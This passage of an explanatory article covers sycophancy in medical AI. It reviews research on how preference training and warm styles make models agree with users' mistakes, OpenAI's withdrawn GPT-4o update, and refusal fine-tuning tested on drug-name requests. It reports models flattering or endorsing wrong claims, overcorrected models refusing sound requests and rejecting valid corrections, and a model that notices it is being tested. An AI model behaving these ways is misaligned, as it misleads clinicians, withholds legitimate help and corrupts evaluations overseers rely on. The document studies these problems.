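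Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and scored replies to them with the preference model behind Claude 2. A persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the endorsement, but it scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers, who couldn't look anything up, also chose the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Ordinary raters may therefore fail to favor truthful replies on the difficult questions where a physician most needs correcting.

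A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics. In the simplest case, the model can only agree with a user's wrong claim or correct it, and a share q of raters prefer the reply that agrees. For an idealised version of the training, their result becomes

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (q / (1 − q))^β

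where β measures how strongly the training pushes the model towards high scores. Suppose the model agrees with the wrong claim 20% of the time before this training (odds of 0.25), and 60% of raters prefer agreement. At β = 1 the model ends up agreeing 27% of the time, and at β = 5 it agrees 65% of the time. If only 40% of raters prefer agreement, the same strong training lowers the rate to 3%.

Shapira and colleagues then used public preference models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of factual questions. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger samples, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that optimising for the Claude 2 preference model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. The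 model they studied was already sycophantic before this optimisation, so ratings can't be the only cause.

Raters may favour replies that agree with the user because they want to be supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes are the biggest problem when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, a hospital that asked physicians to rate answers to their own questions would train its model to agree with them.

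*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated deserved from undeserved agreement in three sets of human ratings. In the Anthropic data, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In a newer set from five countries, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often, but not always, strongest when the user was right. When visitors to a public website compared replies to a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, they favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points.

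Developers can also replace human raters with a model that grades replies against written criteria. Shapira and colleagues think this might avoid human bias, but the criteria can contain the same bias. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write criteria for "supportiveness", the criteria rewarded replies that validated the user's views. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on criteria for 20 values of this kind. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the criteria emphasised the value and in 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

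### Friendlier models make more mistakes

Developers also train models to be pleasant. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested how this affects accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing the content, then trained five models from 2024, including the August version of GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

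The warmer models made more mistakes on every test. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase across all tests was 7.4 points, below the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. The gap between the warm and original models was 6.8 points on questions with no added belief or emotion, and 11 points when the user added a wrong belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points came from extra agreement. The rest was a general loss of accuracy, which would also harm a physician who didn't state her opinion.

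To check whether any retraining would have had this effect, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained three of the models on replies in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. All but the smallest of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A hospital that compared models on such tests could therefore choose a warmer version without noticing that it was worse at answering patients. The experiment provides weaker evidence about physicians, because the medical questions were written as if by a relative of the patient.

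### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI completed the release of an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

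The update did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and took the users' approval as evidence of quality. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so the thumbs-up reward is a likely but unproven cause.

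OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and then restored the previous model, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised changes to both training and system prompts. OpenAI later said that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch.

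Newer models have improved, at least by their developers' measures. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet 5 adopted a plausible wrong diagnosis in about a tenth of the conversations run by Manoranjan and colleagues. Anthropic also found that the model was much more likely than its predecessors to remark that it might be in a test. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects of this on behaviour, but if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will understate how often it agrees with real users.

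### Fifty letters about identical drugs

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, is one of the few studies that tested remedies on a medical task. The researchers asked five models to write persuasive letters about 50 drugs, ranging from very common to rare. Each letter was to warn people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and tell them to take the generic version instead, which would be misleading because the two are the same drug. In earlier tests, the models had matched brand names to generic names almost perfectly, so they had the information needed to reject the request.

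In the main test, the researchers gave the model the plain request and then added two instructions. One allowed the model to refuse an illogical request, and the other told it to recall how the two drugs were related before answering.

| Model | Complied with the plain request | Refused when given both instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 100% | 94% |
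| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 100% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 58% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 94% | At least 66% |

(The news release from Mass General Brigham gives 42% as the lowest rate of compliance, but 42% is how often the larger Llama model refused.)

Permission to refuse alone led GPT-4 and GPT-4o to refuse just over 60% of the requests, but it hardly changed the Llama models' responses. With both instructions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o explained in every refusal that the drugs were identical. The smallest model mostly refused without giving that reason, so the user would not learn that the drugs were the same.

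Chen and colleagues point out that the recall instruction can't cover every request, because someone has to know in advance which fact matters. For the patient with the sudden headache, the instruction would have to tell the model to check whether a migraine normally starts that way. A physician who thought to ask that would probably catch the mistake without the model.

The second remedy was fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples. Chen and colleagues collected 300 good refusals from the three GPT models and used them to train GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B. They then tested the models on cancer drugs that weren't in the training examples. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama's from 30% to 99%. GPT-4o mini refused and gave the correct reason for 79% of all requests, and Llama did so for 70%. Training Llama took less than an hour and would have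 cost under $10 on rented hardware.

The fine-tuned models did about as well as before on ten standard tests of general ability, including the three stages of the US medical licensing exam. But they fulfilled fewer of the requests that they should have. Chen and colleagues wrote 20 such requests, ten of them based on real drug safety recalls. After the training, GPT-4o mini fulfilled 15 and Llama fulfilled 12.

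The researchers regard this as a successful balance, partly because the models explained their refusals. But a model that refuses eight of 20 sound requests would be hard to use, although such a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. The real recalls are the most worrying cases because a model has no built-in information about recalls issued after its training. It can only accept or reject the user's claim, and fine-tuning on false warnings may have trained it to reject such claims.

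### Does better behaviour carry over?

A developer can't write training examples for every mistake a clinician might make, so training has to change behaviour in cases it didn't include. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning carried over from common drugs to cancer drugs, and to performers, writers and places with more than one name. But the requests in the experiment all contained the same kind of error, in which the user treats two names for one thing as two things. The experiment didn't test whether the models would object to a different kind of error, such as a physician mistaking a haemorrhage for a migraine.

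Research on other kinds of misbehaviour gives reasons for both hope and doubt. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic experimented on older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though the test situations were very different from those in training. Training on documents about how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about AIs that behaved well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not results in separate audits.

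Jack Lindsey, also of Anthropic, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training can carry over if it teaches reasons, since Lindsey was describing what often happens in practice. Neither source measured whether models agree with a clinician's mistakes, so it remains a guess that teaching a model why an adviser should be independent would work better than showing it thousands of corrected diagnoses.

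The tests of models alone also suggest that a model that resists one kind of pressure may give in to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted demanding patients but not users who objected to its diagnoses. Training that changes one behaviour can make another worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models on everyday chatbot replies after rewriting only their style, and the models gave more wrong answers about medicine.

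A hospital therefore can't assume that a model that scores well on general tests of sycophancy will resist the staff's mistakes, and would have to test the model on the hospital's own cases after every update.

### What a hospital can change without retraining

Most hospitals and software makers can't retrain a commercial model, but they can control its input, most simply by changing the system prompt. Chen and colleagues' instructions worked well on drug names, and outside medicine, Naveed and Fain's instruction to put accuracy before agreement also helped. But when Lopez and colleagues told models to do their own analysis, most were still misled by a clinician's mistaken reasoning. This may be because Chen's team told the models what to check, while an instruction to be independent leaves them to work out where the clinician went wrong.

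System prompts can also do harm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher used them to make three of their models warmer without retraining. The effects were weaker and less consistent than those of training, but accuracy still fell by up to 14 points when users stated a wrong belief. A hospital that tells its chatbot to be supportive of busy staff might make it more likely to agree with them when they are wrong.

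Information about the user can also make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages from invented people, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Chatbots that remember their users build up similar profiles, so a hospital could switch memory off for diagnostic questions. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

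Software could also reword the user's claim as a question before the model sees it, since Dubois and colleagues found that questions draw less sycophancy than statements. "This is her usual migraine" could become "Is this her usual migraine?", but that still names the diagnosis. Asking "What could explain this headache?" instead would remove the diagnosis and produce a blind second opinion, provided the rest of the prompt is neutral. No published trial appears to have tested automatic rewording with clinicians.

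A second model can check the first model's answer for faults, but it will be much less useful if it is also shown the clinician's opinion. In the earlier example with two diagnoses, an AI that agreed automatically half the time flagged 16 of the physician's 40 wrong diagnoses. Suppose the second model has the same fault. If the two models' errors and moments of automatic agreement are unrelated, at least one of them will flag about 26 of the 40. If they always fail on the same cases, the number stays at 16. A single model that isn't shown the physician's opinion would flag 32, and it would raise 12 false alarms, about as many as the 11 from the pair with unrelated failures.

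The traffic light in the second Lahore trial comes closest to a clinical test of a critic. But ChatGPT's recommendations were written in advance, so the trial didn't test whether a critic detects an error that the model has repeated from the user.

| Change | Who makes it | Tested on clinical tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for agreeing with false claims during training | Developer | No |
| Fine-tuning on examples of refusal | Developer, or a hospital with access | Yes, on drug names (Chen and colleagues) |
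| Instructions to refuse and to recall facts | Hospital or software maker | Yes, on drug names (Chen and colleagues) |
| Instruction to analyse the case independently | Hospital or software maker | Yes, with poor results in most models (Lopez and colleagues) |
| Leaving out the user's profile | Hospital or software maker | No, only with invented people (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) |
| Rewording a claim as a neutral question | Hospital or software maker | Apparently not as an automatic step |
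| Second model as critic | Hospital or software maker | Yes, with physicians, but combined with a reminder (Lahore) |

The penalty in the first row comes from Shapira and colleagues. It lowers a reply's score if the reply agrees with a false claim, and they prove that the right penalty would stop training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. They haven't trained a model this way. To use it in medicine, a developer would need many cases in which experts had established that the clinician was wrong, and a reliable way to detect agreement, even when a model only implies it by leaving something out.

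### When a model disagrees too much

A developer can eliminate sycophancy by making a model contradict everyone, so a low rate of agreement with mistakes isn't enough to show that a model has improved. In its assessment of Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy fell while "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, rose slightly. One would expect this if the same training affects both.

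Overcorrection is more dangerous when it makes a model reject valid corrections. A physician may know something that isn't in the prompt from examining the patient, speaking to her family or reading a test result. In simulations by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning seldom gave way to clinicians who were wrong, but it also rejected most valid corrections. The rates at which it gave way in the two cases differed by only about 20 percentage points.

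Many tests of sycophancy would miss this. Even the careful grading by Bhattacharjee and colleagues counts strong challenges to valid claims separately, so they don't affect a model's rate of inappropriate agreement. A hospital should therefore include both cases in which the clinician is right and cases in which she is wrong, and compare how often the model changes its answer in each.

Needless disagreement also wastes time and reduces trust. Clinicians may learn to ignore a model that keeps flagging sound diagnoses as doubtful, as they have with irrelevant drug alerts.

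Users may dislike even a well-judged correction, as the ratings in Naveed and Fain's experiment suggest. A company that competes for users therefore has a reason to make its model somewhat more agreeable again, and a hospital that buys the model has little control over this unless it tests each new version. Explaining corrections may partly solve the problem, since a correction with an explanation scored far better than a bare one in Sharma and colleagues' results. A model could explain that the sudden onset doesn't fit a migraine, and the physician could check that against the notes.

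### The mistakes that an honest model makes

Removing sycophancy would not remove automation bias. The planted errors in the first Lahore trial, for example, had nothing to do with the physicians' opinions. The researchers at Mass General Brigham want to improve the models and also train clinicians and patients to look for errors, because they doubt developers can fit a model to every type of user.

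An honest model could even lead to more errors of this kind. In the example with two diagnoses, the AI automatically agrees with the physician half the time. If it stopped doing so, her wrong final diagnoses would fall from 30 to 20 per 100 patients. The AI would support 8 of her mistakes instead of 24, but it would talk her out of 12 correct diagnoses instead of 6, because it would object more often and sometimes be wrong.

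Those 12 patients need a physician who checks an objection before accepting it. She may be less inclined to check, though, because the model will justifiably seem more credible than before.
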